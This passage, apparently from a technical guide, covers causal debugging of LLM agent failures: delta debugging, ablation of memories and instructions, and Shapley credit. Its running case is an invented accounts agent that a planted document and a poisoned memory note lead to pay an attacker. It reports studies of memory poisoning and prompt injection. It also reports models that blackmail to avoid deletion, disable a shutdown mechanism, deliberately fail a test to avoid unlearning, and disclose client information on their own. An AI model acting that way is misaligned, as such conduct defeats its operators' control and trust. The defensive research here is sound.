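Three studies from 2026 apply delta debugging to language models, each reducing the text given to a model for a single answer. None runs ddmin on a whole agent episode, with tool calls, stored state and an environment that changes as the agent works. Their results can help estimate the difficulties such a search would face, but they don't show that it would work.

*Delta Debugging for LLM-integrated Systems* (Zhu, Mansur and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest reduction, from 502 input segments to 3, in an internal Amazon service that checks whether staff have entered contract terms correctly. The service kept reporting that identical account numbers were different. The team put a unique marker around each segment and told the model to cite the markers it used in its reasoning. The model cited 21, and delta debugging reduced these to 3 in 28 runs: an instruction,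 a piece of the contract and the matching data entry. The instruction required a strict match of 12-digit numbers, so the model rejected numbers written with hyphens. Correcting the instruction fixed the error.

Most of that reduction, from 502 segments to 21, came from the model's own citations. Zhu and colleagues tested whether such citations can be trusted, using a separate set of questions about family trees. Ten of eleven models answered correctly at most 5% of the time when the cited segments were removed, and all eleven were always right when given only those segments.

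The answers to those questions follow from a few stated facts, and those facts are fairly easy to cite. If the accounts assistant had to cite its source for the account number, it would probably name the note it retrieved at step 31, because the document it read at step 6 would no longer be in its history.

The method also differs from ordinary ddmin in how it tests a subset. The team wrote the beginning of the model's answer, including only the chosen citations, and let the model finish. The method therefore tests which cited segments lead the model to the wrong answer when its reasoning starts from them. An investigator can't assume that deleting the other segments from the input would have the same effect.

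For errors that appeared in only some runs, the team scored each segment instead of searching. They ran the same input ten times and, for each segment, subtracted the share of correct runs that cited it from the share of incorrect runs that did. In one contract case, the highest score was 0.70, which helped the team see that the instructions didn't explain what to do when an amendment contradicted the main contract. After they added a sentence on this, all ten runs gave the right answer. Scores like these could also be used as ProbDD's starting probabilities.

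*DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how many tests a reduction takes. The researchers looked for the words that make models refuse harmless requests, removing sentences first and then single words. This reduced "How do I kill a python process running in the background?" to "kill". On average, the search took 10.57 model calls for prompts of about 8 words and 17.66 for prompts of about 18 words. Each test was one call at temperature zero. If each test needed 12 agent runs instead, 18 tests would take 216 runs.

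They then rewrote only the words the search had found. This reduced refusals by 86% on the shorter prompts but by only 52% on the longer ones, apparently because other sensitive wording remained. The original may contain several fragments that can each cause the failure alone, and ddmin returns only one of them.

The reduced version may also not work with another model. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, shortened a 1,749-character worked example that taught models to turn programming requests into logical statements. They accepted a deletion only if the model's output for two requests matched the original output, and matched it again on a repeat. ddmin removed 38% to 87% of the characters, 65% on average, across six open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, each at two temperature settings.

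Two matching results during the search were evidently not enough to show that a version would reproduce the original output reliably. When they ran each final version ten more times at a temperature of zero, two of the six models no longer did. One of them produced a required expression in only one of the ten runs.

They also gave each model the versions shortened for the other five. At a temperature of zero, only 8 of the 30 combinations fully reproduced the original output, and another 8 gave no valid output. The version shortened for one model worked with none of the others. Teams that plan to test several agents, or later versions of the same agent, should therefore keep some longer versions of the episode as well as the shortest one.

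### When length is part of the cause

A 1-minimal result can be misleading when the failure depends on the amount of material. Zeller found that flex, a tool for building text scanners, crashed on any sequence of at least 2,121 characters without a line break or a null character. ddmin reduced the input to 2,122 characters in 494 tests, then took more than 10,000 further tests to remove one more. The final input is 1-minimal because removing any single character stops the crash, but the crash is caused by the input's length rather than by any particular character.

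Something similar could happen to the accounts assistant. The eight-block search assumed that the bookkeeping in blocks 3 to 7 made no difference. Suppose instead that the supplier document came from an unfamiliar email address, and that the agent usually notices this if it can still see the document when it pays. In the recorded episode, the bookkeeping made the history so long that the software replaced it with a summary at step 22, and the agent could no longer see the document.

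Deleting one block of bookkeeping would leave the history long enough to trigger a summary before the payment. Deleting three might make it too short, and the agent would then pay the genuine account. ddmin would therefore keep a more or less arbitrary two or three blocks, depending on the order of its tests. A reader could waste a lot of time looking for a connection between expense claims and the false bank details.

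Extra material can also change a model's behavior even when nothing has been summarized. In the family-tree tests, Amazon's small Nova Lite model answered 71.7% of questions correctly with the full text and all of them with only the segments it had cited. If a wrong answer had been the failure under study, deleting text that the model never cited as a reason for its answer would have made the failure disappear.

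To test for this, the investigator can replace filler instead of deleting it. The replacement should be unrelated work with about the same number of tokens, steps and tool calls, and no mention of suppliers or bank details. The invented rates below show what the investigator might find for the accounts assistant.

| What happens between blocks 2 and 8 | Summary before the payment? | Wrong payments |
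|---|---|---|
| The original bookkeeping | Yes | 70% |
| Nothing | No | 20% |
| Unrelated work of the same length | Yes | 70% |
| Nothing, but the software makes a summary after block 2 | Yes | 70% |
| Unrelated work of the same length, with summaries switched off | No | 20% |

The failure returns when unrelated work replaces the bookkeeping, so the content of the bookkeeping doesn't matter. It also returns when there is no filler but the software still makes a summary, and it stays rare when there is filler but no summary. Length matters here only because it triggers the summary. If the failure rate in the last row had stayed at 70%, the failure would not have required a summary, and the length of the history or the distance between the document and the payment could have been responsible.

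To test whether distance or total length explains the failures, the investigator can keep summaries off and move the same unrelated work before block 2. The history is then just as long when the agent pays, but the document is much closer to the payment. If the failure rate falls, distance matters. If it stays the same, total length is the better explanation. Repeating the comparison with a second kind of filler would help check whether the first affects the agent for some other reason.

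ddmin can make such replacements from the start. Each "removal" then swaps a block for neutral material of the same length, and the algorithm works as before. Once the search has found the blocks whose content matters, a final pass tries to delete the neutral material. If the wrong payment survives, the episode can be short. If it doesn't, the investigator has learned that length, distance or summarization is part of the cause. For the accounts assistant, the shortest useful scenario would then be block 2, a forced summary and block 8.

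## Removing or replacing planted content and stored state

The accounts assistant's episode now contains only the supplier document, a summary and the payment, but the investigator still doesn't know which words led the agent to pay the attacker's account. The investigator can look for them by removing or changing one item at a time, but the result depends on what replaces the item and whether another copy remains elsewhere.

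### What each kind of edit isolates

Pakhomov and Nijkamp name four ways to edit the history an agent sees: correcting an error in place, attributing the same words to a different source, substituting inert filler of the same length, and inserting an error where there was none. Plain deletion is simpler but harder to interpret, because it changes several things at once. Deleting the accounts assistant's saved note, for example, removes the false number, shortens the history, and may leave the assistant with no account number at all.

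The invented rates below come from editing the note in the memory store just before the agent retrieves it at step 31.

| Edit to the saved note | Pays the attacker | Pays the supplier | What the edit tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 4% | |
| Delete it | 5% | 55% | Everything the note contributed |
| Replace it with an unrelated note of equal length | 5% | 55% | Whether the content mattered, or only the presence of a note |
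| Put in the genuine number and keep the other words | 5% | 93% | The false number alone |
| Keep the false number and make the other words neutral | 90% | 4% | The wording around the number |
| Keep every word but label it as the supplier's text | 60% | 25% | The weight the agent gives to its own notes |

Deleting the note and replacing it with an unrelated one give the same result, so the drop doesn't come from a shorter history or an empty search. But in 40% of those continuations the agent pays nobody, so some of the apparent safety comes from the agent having no account number to use. When the note contains the genuine number, the agent can still complete the task, and it nearly always pays the right account. Correcting the number is therefore the best single test of the false number's effect. The 40% of continuations with no payment are also a reason to record correct payments as well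 as wrong ones.

All of these edits start from a failing episode, so they test whether something in the note was necessary for the failure. To test whether the note is sufficient, the investigator takes an episode with a clean supplier document and no saved note, and inserts the false note before step 31. If wrong payments rise from 0% to 89%, the note can cause the failure without any other planted content.

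The best evidence on neutral filler comes from conversations, not tool-using agents. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2027) replayed conversations in which users revealed a task bit by bit. They replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", either once or repeated to match the original length. In 264 conversations, the average score (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose by 0.069 with the short version and 0.068 with the long one, so the shorter history didn't explain the improvement. The long version matched the original length only approximately, because they counted words rather than tokens.

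Replacing content with neutral filler can also do harm, because it removes useful material. Across 2,973 conversations, the short version raised scores by 0.027 on average, but it lowered them by 0.133 on coding tasks and by 0.149 for DeepSeek V3.2. Some results would have changed on a rerun without any edits, so Li and colleagues also ran an unedited control on 40 conversations with a smaller model. They replaced 219 replies, one at a time. Compared with the control, 57 replacements improved the result, 35 made it worse and 127 made no difference.

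### The same words from another source

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested whether models treat a claim differently depending on its source. They placed a wrong claim in a model's own earlier reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other versions, they also presented the claim as a user message, tool result or memory entry, using a hash to confirm that the wording was identical. Models openly rejected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it came from outside, and the increase was statistically significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. Llama-3.3-70B never rejected wrong arithmetic in its own reasoning, but it rejected the same claim 87% of the time when it reappeared as a memory entry and only 3% of the time when it reappeared as a tool result.

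The claim appeared once in the baseline but twice in the other versions, so some of the increase could come from repetition. Other experiments could easily have the same flaw. Chen and colleagues partly addressed it for one model by setting the second copy apart with brackets or tags that named no source. They attributed some of the increase to that separation and the rest to the source label.

They also measured whether models openly rejected the claim, and found that models often reached the right answer without mentioning the error. For the accounts assistant, the investigator should move the note from one source to another, leaving no copy in the first, and count the payments.

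Pakhomov and Nijkamp have designed but not run an experiment that would vary error content, source and length from the same restored states, and score whether the agent completes its task. Until someone runs it, it is hard to say which of the three usually matters most in long agent episodes.

### Changing what the agent sees or what it has already done

Editing the history doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Deleting the supplier document after step 9 barely reduces wrong payments, from 90% to perhaps 89%, because the false number is already in the memory store. Someone who ran only this test could conclude that the document was harmless, although replacing its planted line before step 6 would have prevented the payment.

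By step 32 the agent has retrieved the note, and the number is in both the history and the memory store. The investigator can correct the number in either place or in both. The rates are again invented.

| Number in the history | Number in the memory store | Pays the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| False | False | 98% |
| False | Genuine | 97% |
| Genuine | False | 15% |
| Genuine | Genuine | 1% |

Correcting only the memory store has no measurable effect, because the agent has already read the false number. Making the same correction one step earlier cut wrong payments from 90% to 5%. Correcting only the history helps a lot, but the agent sometimes looks the supplier up again and finds the false number still in the memory store.

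That third row also describes an impossible situation, because the history shows the agent retrieving the genuine number from a store that holds the false one. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that such an edit measures only the direct effect of what the agent sees, with the environment left unchanged. To measure the false number's full effect, the investigator has to fork the episode before the number entered it, or correct both the history and the environment.

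They cite one experiment that changes the history and one that changes the environment. In a repeated game where agents could cooperate or not, Liu and colleagues changed only the history, replacing the record of 78 of the 80 earlier rounds with an invented cooperative one. This raised one model's cooperation from 6.9% to 97.4%. ChainSWE, which changes the environment, tests coding agents on a series of bugs. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each fix from a correct repository, and 36.5% when they inherited the results of their own earlier work.

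Lin and colleagues describe how one stored memory can leave traces in summaries, search indexes, lessons the agent has drawn and copies shared with other agents. In a study they cite, an agent repeatedly turned its experience into reusable skills. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance, and removing every skill derived from them recovered more, but not all of it. They also cite evidence that reusing cached computations, instead of processing the same visible text afresh, can change a model's decision. An investigator who edits a history should therefore discard any cache built from the old version.

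Searching the snapshot for the false account number will find exact copies but may miss copies that are paraphrased or formatted differently. To check for these, the investigator can replace the number in the memory note with a tracer, the number of a third account that appears nowhere else, and see which account the agent pays. If the agent pays the third account in 89% of continuations and the attacker's original account in 1%, it is usually taking the number from the note. If it still pays the original account in most continuations, it is taking the number from another copy.

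### Writing, retrieving and using a memory

In the invented figures for the accounts assistant, the agent saves the number in 76% of continuations, retrieves the saved note in 91% of those, and pays the attacker in 98% of those where it retrieves the note. Multiplying the three gives 68%, the share of all continuations in which the agent pays after retrieving the note. The overall failure rate is 70%, and the other two points or so come from continuations in which the agent never saves or never retrieves the note but rereads the document.

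Published attack rates often cover only part of this chain. Lin and colleagues cite InjecMEM, an attack that succeeded in 76.6% of the cases in which the agent retrieved the planted memory, but in only 35.6% overall, so the agent must have retrieved it a little less than half the time. Comparing the 76.6% with another attack's overall rate would greatly overstate InjecMEM's relative danger.

The investigator can break the accounts assistant's chain at each link.

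| Link | Fork before step | Edit | Wrong payments without the edit | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 | Put the genuine number in the document | 70% | 0% |
| Writing | 9 | Discard the note but report that the save succeeded | 70% | 5% |
| Retrieval | 31 | Keep the note but return no result for the lookup | 90% | 5% |
| Use | 32 | Put the genuine number in the history and the memory store | 98% | 1% |

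If the memory tool returned an error at step 9, the agent might become suspicious or save the number elsewhere, and the test would then include its reaction to the error. Having the tool report success without saving the note avoids this, but the history would then record a note that the store doesn't contain.

Each edit prevents nearly all the wrong payments, so the usual route to the wrong payment needs every link. The four reductions can't be shares of responsibility, because they add up to 317 percentage points. The rates along the route multiply, so halving any one of them roughly halves the wrong payments, and a team can choose whichever link is easiest to repair.

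### MemAudit

When an agent has hundreds of stored memories, investigators have to choose which to test. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, May 2026) starts from harmful outcomes that have already occurred. For each outcome, it deletes one of the retrieved memories at a time, reruns the retrieval and has the agent answer again. A memory's score is the total reduction in harm from deleting it across all the harmful outcomes. The method combines this with a second score, which measures how strongly the memory contradicts others on similar subjects. It then deletes the memories with the highest combined scores and reruns the tasks.

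The attacks reached the agent's memory through ordinary interactions. One attack made the agent give wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on a certain subject, and the other steered purchases in a simulated shop toward a particular product. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Task and model | Before | Random deletion | Replay score only | Contradiction score only | Both |
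|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70% | 74% | 32% | 46% | 0% |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70% | 70% | 28% | 49% | 10% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83% | 87% | 48% | 47% | 0% |

Replay alone is clearly better than random deletion, but many attacks still work. One likely reason is that another poisoned memory takes the place of the deleted one, so deleting any single memory seems to make little difference.

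The zero attack success rates are probably optimistic. Tan and colleagues got them by giving the replay score 60% of the weight, and no other weight they report brings the rate close to zero. For GPT-4o on the questions, 34% of attacks still worked at a weight of 40%, and 29% at 80%. They also reran the same tasks that had supplied the harmful outcomes, so the results don't show how well the cleaned memory works on new tasks.

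The method also fails abruptly once poisoned entries make up too much of the memory store. On the questions, it stopped nearly all attacks when 20% of entries were poisoned. At 25%, between 40% and 70% of attacks still worked, depending on the model, and at 50% nearly all did. In the shop, the method succeeded completely at 15% and failed almost completely at 24%. Testing memories one at a time no longer works once several of them support the same action, so the investigator then needs the methods for joint causes in the next section.

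### DriftGuard and the ordinary-looking memory

*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline-booking agent that retrieved five memories before making a payment. One read like routine guidance but gave an attacker's address as the place to send payments. The agent followed it, leaked the user's credentials and reported a successful booking. Another memory looked suspicious because its wording was unusual, it was highly relevant to the request and the model paid a lot of attention to it, but it was harmless. Only neutralizing the memory with the attacker's address prevented the leak.

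Pan and colleagues restore the state just before an action and run two continuations with the same seed. In one, a language model has rewritten a single memory to remove anything harmful and keep the useful facts. They record whether the next action changes, whether an attack stops, whether a policy violation stops, and whether the user's task now succeeds. They repeat the pair three times and take the majority result for each of these four outcomes.

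With only three pairs, chance could easily produce an apparent effect. Suppose the attack succeeds 70% of the time, the memory has no effect on it, and the two continuations in each pair vary independently. The attack would then appear only in the original in 21% of pairs, and this would happen in at least two of three pairs 11% of the time. Using the same seed for both continuations should reduce this, but hosted models don't guarantee repeatable output. The scoring also ignores pairs in which the attack appears only in the edited version, which would show how much of the apparent effect is chance. Subtracting the edited version's failure rate from the original's takes both kinds of pair into account.

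The rewriting has its own weakness, because the language model has to recognize the harmful part of a memory to remove it. A false account number looks like any other, so the rewritten note might still contain it, and the investigator would see no change. Pan and colleagues discard pairs in which the rewriting failed to remove the suspected cause, which protects their data but doesn't help someone who doesn't yet know what to suspect. Replacing stored values with verified ones, as with the genuine account number, avoids this problem.

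Testing every memory this way is slow, so they trained a small model to predict the results from what is known before the action. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, the predictor found 55% to 73% of the harmful memories on three benchmarks while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. The best general-purpose model they tried, Claude Opus 5 with worked examples, found 40% to 56% at the same false-alarm rate. On the hardest benchmark, only about 4% of memories were harmful, so roughly four of every five flagged memories would be harmless. The predictor is therefore accurate enough to choose which memories to replay first, but not to identify the cause.

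Rewriting suspect memories works better as a defense than as a way to find the cause, because a defense does little damage if it rewrites a few harmless memories. In one benchmark's tests with dormant memories that activate on certain topics, neutralizing the flagged memories cut the attack success rate from 77% to 3% and raised task success from 12% to 56%. Since the defense can rewrite several memories at once, these results don't show that any particular memory was responsible. Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that editing one memory at a time misses interactions between memories.

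### A pattern that came from the benchmark

Counting where the planted content was in a large set of failures is a poor substitute for these experiments. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took the counting approach with ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs on 300 pairs of tasks, each pair having a benign and an attacked version. Among the 9,199 unsafe runs they could classify, 84.9% had received the planted content in a response from an online service. The others received it from local files, memory or tool descriptions.

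This figure mostly reflects how the benchmark's designers built the tasks, since 225 of the 266 classified task pairs (84.6%) delivered their planted content through service responses. It is therefore not a strong reason to screen service responses first. The unsafe share of attacked runs was almost the same for service responses (58%) and local sources (56%). After adjusting for the type of attack and the behavior it aimed at, the odds of an unsafe action were 1.15 times as high for service responses as for local sources, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02.

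Local sources look worse when the count is restricted to runs in which the agent demonstrably met the planted content, with unsafe actions in 66% of local runs and 58% of service runs. But the two groups aren't comparable, because the analysis could locate the first exposure in 97% of the service runs and only 69% of the local ones. Agents also failed more of the service tasks without an attack, 13.5% compared with 8.8% of the local ones. A fair test would deliver the same content by both routes within the same task, from the same restored state.

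### An innocuous instruction behind a planted threat

An investigator may think to edit only the planted content, because somebody put it there to cause trouble. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 post on investigating why models misbehave, reports an experiment by Hopman and colleagues on models that resort to blackmail when they learn that someone plans to delete them. The prompt also told the model to consider what its situation implied "for your ability to continue pursuing your goals". Removing that instruction cut the blackmail rate in Claude Opus 4.1 from 86% to 18%.

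At least 68 of every 86 cases of blackmail (79%) therefore depended on the instruction. The threat may well have been necessary too, but it was not the whole cause. A test that removed only the threat could have shown a large drop in blackmail and led to the misleading conclusion that the model blackmails people to save itself. The post also cites work by Macar and colleagues, who found that sentences of self-preservation reasoning had a negligible effect on the blackmail rate, so the reasons a model writes down need testing like anything else in the history.

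An investigator should ablate the standing instructions and tool descriptions as well as the suspicious items. For example, the accounts assistant's instructions might include a legitimate line telling it to use saved supplier details where it has them, which usually saves time. If removing that line lowered wrong payments from 90% to 35%, the company would have a fix that doesn't depend on catching the next false document. Adding an instruction can be just as informative. In another case the post describes, models working on math problems disabled a shutdown mechanism, but stopped doing so once the prompt made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority.

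### Automating the edits

Someone still has to think of the instruction to test, and a language model can do some of that work. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system released in August that finds and investigates unexpected behavior. It samples 30 responses to each prompt, and one model picks out anything odd. An investigating agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments, each of which edits the prompt and measures how often the behavior recurs. A separate model judges whether the results support the proposed explanation. In one case, the Gemma model wrote a faulty random-number function, apparently because the function's inputs had misleading names. If that explanation is right, renaming the inputs should prevent the error, which can be tested.

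Karvonen and colleagues treat the measured results as data but the written explanations as fallible, since a model wrote them and may have left out something important. They then used the results to test tools that read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Claude Opus 4.8 was given a transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behavior. In some versions of the test, it could also query one of three activation-reading tools.

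None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two target models, and this held across three families of predicting models. The tools' output usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behavior, but these were already visible in the transcript, and the output almost never indicated whether the feature caused the behavior. Most of the behaviors were simple, such as coding mistakes, so the tools might do better on something like deliberate concealment. For now, a reading of the accounts assistant's activations that mentions "bank details" would be a reason to edit the note and check whether the assistant's behavior changes, but it would not replace that test.

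Training on the experiments worked better. Two Qwen models trained to predict how edits would change their own behavior also got better at judging whether removing a planted hint would change their answer, even though their training included no hints. A predictor like this could help rank dozens of documents, notes and instructions for ablation, so that the first few hundred continuations test the most likely causes.

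## Failures that need several causes together

Removing one item at a time measures each item's effect with everything else left in place. This measurement can be badly misleading when two items cause the failure only together, or when one can replace the other.

Two invented variants of the accounts assistant show both problems. In each, the investigator forks the episode at step 31 and removes notes from the memory store. In the first, the assistant's instructions require a second message to confirm any change of bank, so the attacker has planted a forged confirmation as well as the false number. The agent has saved a note of each.

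| Both needed | Confirmation note kept | Confirmation note removed |
|---|---|---|
| Number note kept | 90% | 5% |
| Number note removed | 5% | 5% |

Removing either note cuts wrong payments by 85 points, and removing both cuts them by the same amount. Each note therefore looks responsible for the whole failure, and adding their separate effects gives 170 points, twice the actual reduction.

In the second variant, the assistant needs no confirmation, and it has saved the false number in two separate notes.

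| Either suffices | Second note kept | Second note removed |
|---|---|---|
| First note kept | 90% | 88% |
| First note removed | 88% | 5% |

Now removing either note alone makes a difference of only two points, which would take about 5,300 runs of each version to detect. An investigator would probably dismiss both notes, even though removing them together prevents nearly all the wrong payments.

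Sharma (2026), in *CausalLoss-Fin*, tested this by planting causes in simulated payment systems, where messages can arrive late or not at all. Repairing one message at a time found a true cause in all 126 episodes that needed two faults together, and in none of the 70 where either fault was enough. Searching for the smallest set of messages whose joint repair removes the loss, starting with single messages, worked in every episode and took 2.3 replays on average. The agents were fixed programs, so each test needed only one replay, whereas a language-model agent would need perhaps a dozen.

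Full redundancy was uncommon when Sharma didn't plant it. In 5.6% of episodes where faults caused a loss, repairing any one fault alone appeared to make no difference. But in 27.8%, the effects of single repairs didn't add up to the total effect, so some kind of interaction between faults was fairly common in this simulation.

The choice of candidate causes also affects the result. A method that could change only the agent's actions attributed to the agent all $114,383 in losses that faulty messages had caused. For the accounts assistant, the candidates should include tool errors and missing messages as well as steps and notes.

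### Finding the other minimal cases

ddmin returns one minimal case, even when there are several. In the second variant it would keep one note and discard the other, depending on the order of its tests. A team that then blocked only the source of the surviving note would still see wrong payments 88% of the time. *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025) lists "unambiguity" among the assumptions of delta debugging, meaning that one specific set of parts causes the failure, not two separate sets independently.

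Logicians have a similar problem when a set of requirements contradicts itself in several places. *Recursive Online Enumeration of All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* (Bendík, Černá and Beneš, 2017) gives an algorithm that lists the minimal contradictory sets one by one, using any test with a yes-or-no answer. Applying it to failures requires that a selection of items that fails still fails when more items are added.

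The algorithm repeatedly tests the largest selection the rules haven't settled. If it fails, a reducer such as ddmin shrinks it to a new minimal case. If it doesn't, the items left out are a minimal fix, because removing them stops the failure and putting any one of them back restores the failure.

Suppose the assistant needs a confirmation and has four notes. A and B both contain the false number, C records the forged confirmation, and D is an unrelated reminder.

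| Notes kept | Wrong payment? | What the investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | Yes | Shrinks to the minimal case A and C |
| B, C, D | Yes | Shrinks to the minimal case B and C |
| A, B, D | No | Removing C is a minimal fix |
| C, D | No | Removing A and B together is a minimal fix |

The outcome of every other selection follows from the two rules, so the search is complete. *Generalizing Redundancy in Propositional Logic* (2012) describes the general connection between minimal cases and minimal fixes. Every minimal fix includes at least one item from each minimal case, and a complete list of either determines the other. Here, removing C is enough because it appears in both cases.

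The number of minimal cases can grow exponentially with the number of items, but the investigator can stop at any point and keep the cases found so far. A bigger concern is that the rules hold only approximately for agents, because extra material can prevent a failure. One of Sharma's programs, which shipped goods at the first sign of payment, lost slightly less money with the faults than without them because a missing message sometimes stopped it from shipping too early. Each case and fix on the final list therefore needs its own new runs.

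An investigator who only wants a repair can run ddmin on the removals instead. They first remove every suspicious memory and check that the wrong payments stop. ddmin then searches for a smaller set of removals that still stops them. This should suit the heavily poisoned memory stores where MemAudit failed by deleting one memory at a time.

### Why Kimi K2.5 disclosed a client

In 2026, Aditya and Gerson investigated an action with several causes. They asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment for a company in Myanmar. Its files included a legal review revealing that the company's main client used the product for mass surveillance of ethnic minorities. In 65% of runs, the model disclosed its concerns, usually by adding them to the email. Aditya and Gerson then edited the files and instructions.

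| Edit | Runs with disclosure |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Warn that disclosure would seriously damage the company | 64% |
| Move the company from Myanmar to Sweden | 59% |
| Add an assessment that the work is legal | 56% |
| State that investors face no financial risk | 54% |
| Remove a sentence about the workflow being automated | 51% |
| Remove the ethical concern, with vehicles under surveillance instead of people | 35% |
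| Combine several of the removals | About 3% |
| Replace all the surveillance material with routine content | 0% |

Ethical concern had the largest single effect, but more than half of the disclosures remained after it was removed. It may still have motivated some of these, because the model gave ethics-related reasons in 26% of cases after that edit, down from 84%. The stated reasons alone would have suggested a different ranking, since in the unedited version the model cited investor protection in 100% of disclosures and legal compliance in 97%, both more often than ethics.

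The country seemed unimportant at first because the drop from 65% to 59% was not statistically significant. It mattered only after the investigators removed several stronger reasons and a cue that the company was misrepresenting its business. With the stronger reasons gone, the rates were as follows.

| | Misrepresentation cue kept | Cue removed |
|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 18% | 19% |
| Sweden | 13% | 3% |

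Removing the cue alone made no difference and changing the country alone made little, but doing both cut disclosure by 15 points. Either the cue or the original country seems to have been enough to cause some of the disclosures. Changing the country cut disclosure by 16 points without the cue, compared with 5 points with it. Confirming that 11-point difference, with a 5% chance of error in each direction, would take about 400 runs of each of the four versions. Confirming that changing the country without the cue lowers disclosure from 19% to 3% would take only about 80 runs of each version.

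They also had to combine edits in their study of DeepSeek R1. The model deliberately did badly on a math test in 60.5% of runs after reading that a high score would stop its release and lead to "unlearning". Using only parts of a clarification of what the user wanted reduced the rate somewhat, while the full set of edits reduced it to 4.2%. An investigator who had stopped at a partial edit might have taken the remaining failures as evidence of self-preservation.

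Nobody knows a model's true reasons, so explanations of its actions can't be checked against them. *Model Incrimination*, a related conference paper, therefore uses agreement between independent experiments as its standard of evidence.

### Sharing credit with the Shapley value

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides a total among contributors who may depend on one another. To apply it to an episode, let v(S) be the failure rate when the agent repeats its recorded actions at the steps in S and decides again at all the others. With two steps, there are two orders in which to fix them to their recorded actions. If step 1 comes first, it changes the failure rate by v(1) − v(∅), where ∅ means that neither step is fixed. If it comes second, it changes the rate by v(1,2) − v(2). Its Shapley value is the average:

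φ₁ = ½[v(1) − v(∅)] + ½[v(1,2) − v(2)]

Swapping the two steps gives φ₂. Adding the two values cancels v(1) and v(2) and leaves v(1,2) − v(∅), so the credit always adds up to the total effect.

The same formula works for notes kept or removed. When the accounts assistant needs both notes, each note gets ½(5 − 5) + ½(90 − 5), or 42.5 points. When either note suffices, each gets ½(88 − 5) + ½(90 − 88), which is also 42.5 points. The Shapley value fixes the double counting in the first case and the false zeros in the second, but it doesn't show which case applies or whether removing one note will help. In the Kimi table, Myanmar gets 10.5 points and the misrepresentation cue gets 4.5.

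Shah checked the method on a synthetic process that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. If each goes wrong with probability q when decided again, then v(∅) = q², v(1) = v(2) = q and v(1,2) = 1. The formula gives each step a share of ½(1 − q²). Shah reports a true total of 0.91, which implies that q is 0.3 and each step's exact share is 0.455. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for these two steps and almost zero for an irrelevant third step, and they added up to 0.909.

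Resampling one step at a time, with all later steps also decided again, would give 0.91 for the first step and 0.70 for the second, which together far exceed the true total. The closeness of both shares to 0.455 is better evidence than the match between 0.909 and 0.91, because the shares add up to the total however the method divides it. Still, a synthetic process can't show whether the credit makes sense for a real agent.

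The exact calculation needs a failure rate for every combination of steps, which is impractical for a 40-step episode. Shah instead samples random orders of the steps, pairing each order with its reverse, and averages each step's contribution. One order of 40 steps needs 41 failure rates, so 50 orders with 20 runs per rate take 41,000 runs. Even in Sharma's simulation, with at most 12 faults per episode and one replay per test, the Shapley calculation took 280 replays per episode.

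Some of the combinations also make little sense. If the agent decides again at step 9 and doesn't save the number, it can't retrieve it at step 31 as it did in the recorded episode. The credit also depends on what replaces a step. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) makes this an explicit choice, with a random action as one option. Replacing a recorded step with a random action could give it quite different credit from replacing it with a fresh decision by the same agent.

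### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl describe two arsonists who each drop a match in a forest. In one version, the forest burns down only if both matches are lit, and in the other, either match is enough. They count both matches as actual causes in both versions. Under their definition, an event is an actual cause if the outcome depends on it, possibly only after some other facts have changed. When either match is enough, the fire depends on the first match once the second is absent. The definition also excludes changes that would interfere with how the outcome came about.

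Bonagiri and colleagues cite Halpern and Pearl's account of causation as the inspiration for their repair score, but they replace only one step at a time. Two redundant steps would therefore both score zero, although Halpern and Pearl would call both causes.

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* adds a measure of how responsible each event is for an outcome. An event's responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that event. In an election won 6–5, each winning voter has a responsibility of 1, because any one of them could have changed the result. In an 11–0 win, five others would have to switch first, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. For the accounts assistant, each note has a responsibility of 1 if both are needed and ½ if either suffices. The Shapley value does not distinguish these two variants.

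The later definition in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) allows the test to hold other facts as they actually were, but not to change them. Under this definition, when either note alone would have been enough, the cause is both notes together, and each is only part of it.

This version also suggests a test for the preemption problem, in which the agent reopens the supplier document if its note is missing. The agent didn't reopen the document after step 31 in the recorded episode, so the investigator can remove the note and also block the document from step 31 onward. If the wrong payments stop, the note caused the recorded payment, even though the document would have caused it if the note had been missing. Preventing future wrong payments still requires dealing with both the note and the document.

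These definitions assume deterministic rules, but an agent's behavior involves chance, so the investigator has to decide how large a change in the failure rate counts as dependence. Halpern and Pearl also stress that whether an event counts as a cause depends on which events the model of the situation includes.

The methods answer different questions, as the two variants show.

| Question | What to compute | Both notes needed | Either note suffices |
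|---|---|---|---|
| What should we fix? | Minimal fixes | Remove either note | Remove both notes |
| What would have sufficed? | Minimal failing cases | The two notes together | Each note alone |
| How should we share credit? | Shapley value | 42.5 points each | 42.5 points each |
| How close was each to being decisive? | Degree of responsibility | 1 each | ½ each |

A team repairing the assistant mostly needs the first row. The Shapley value is worth computing only when somebody has to divide credit, for instance to decide how much work to put into each of several partial defenses.

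### When to test every combination

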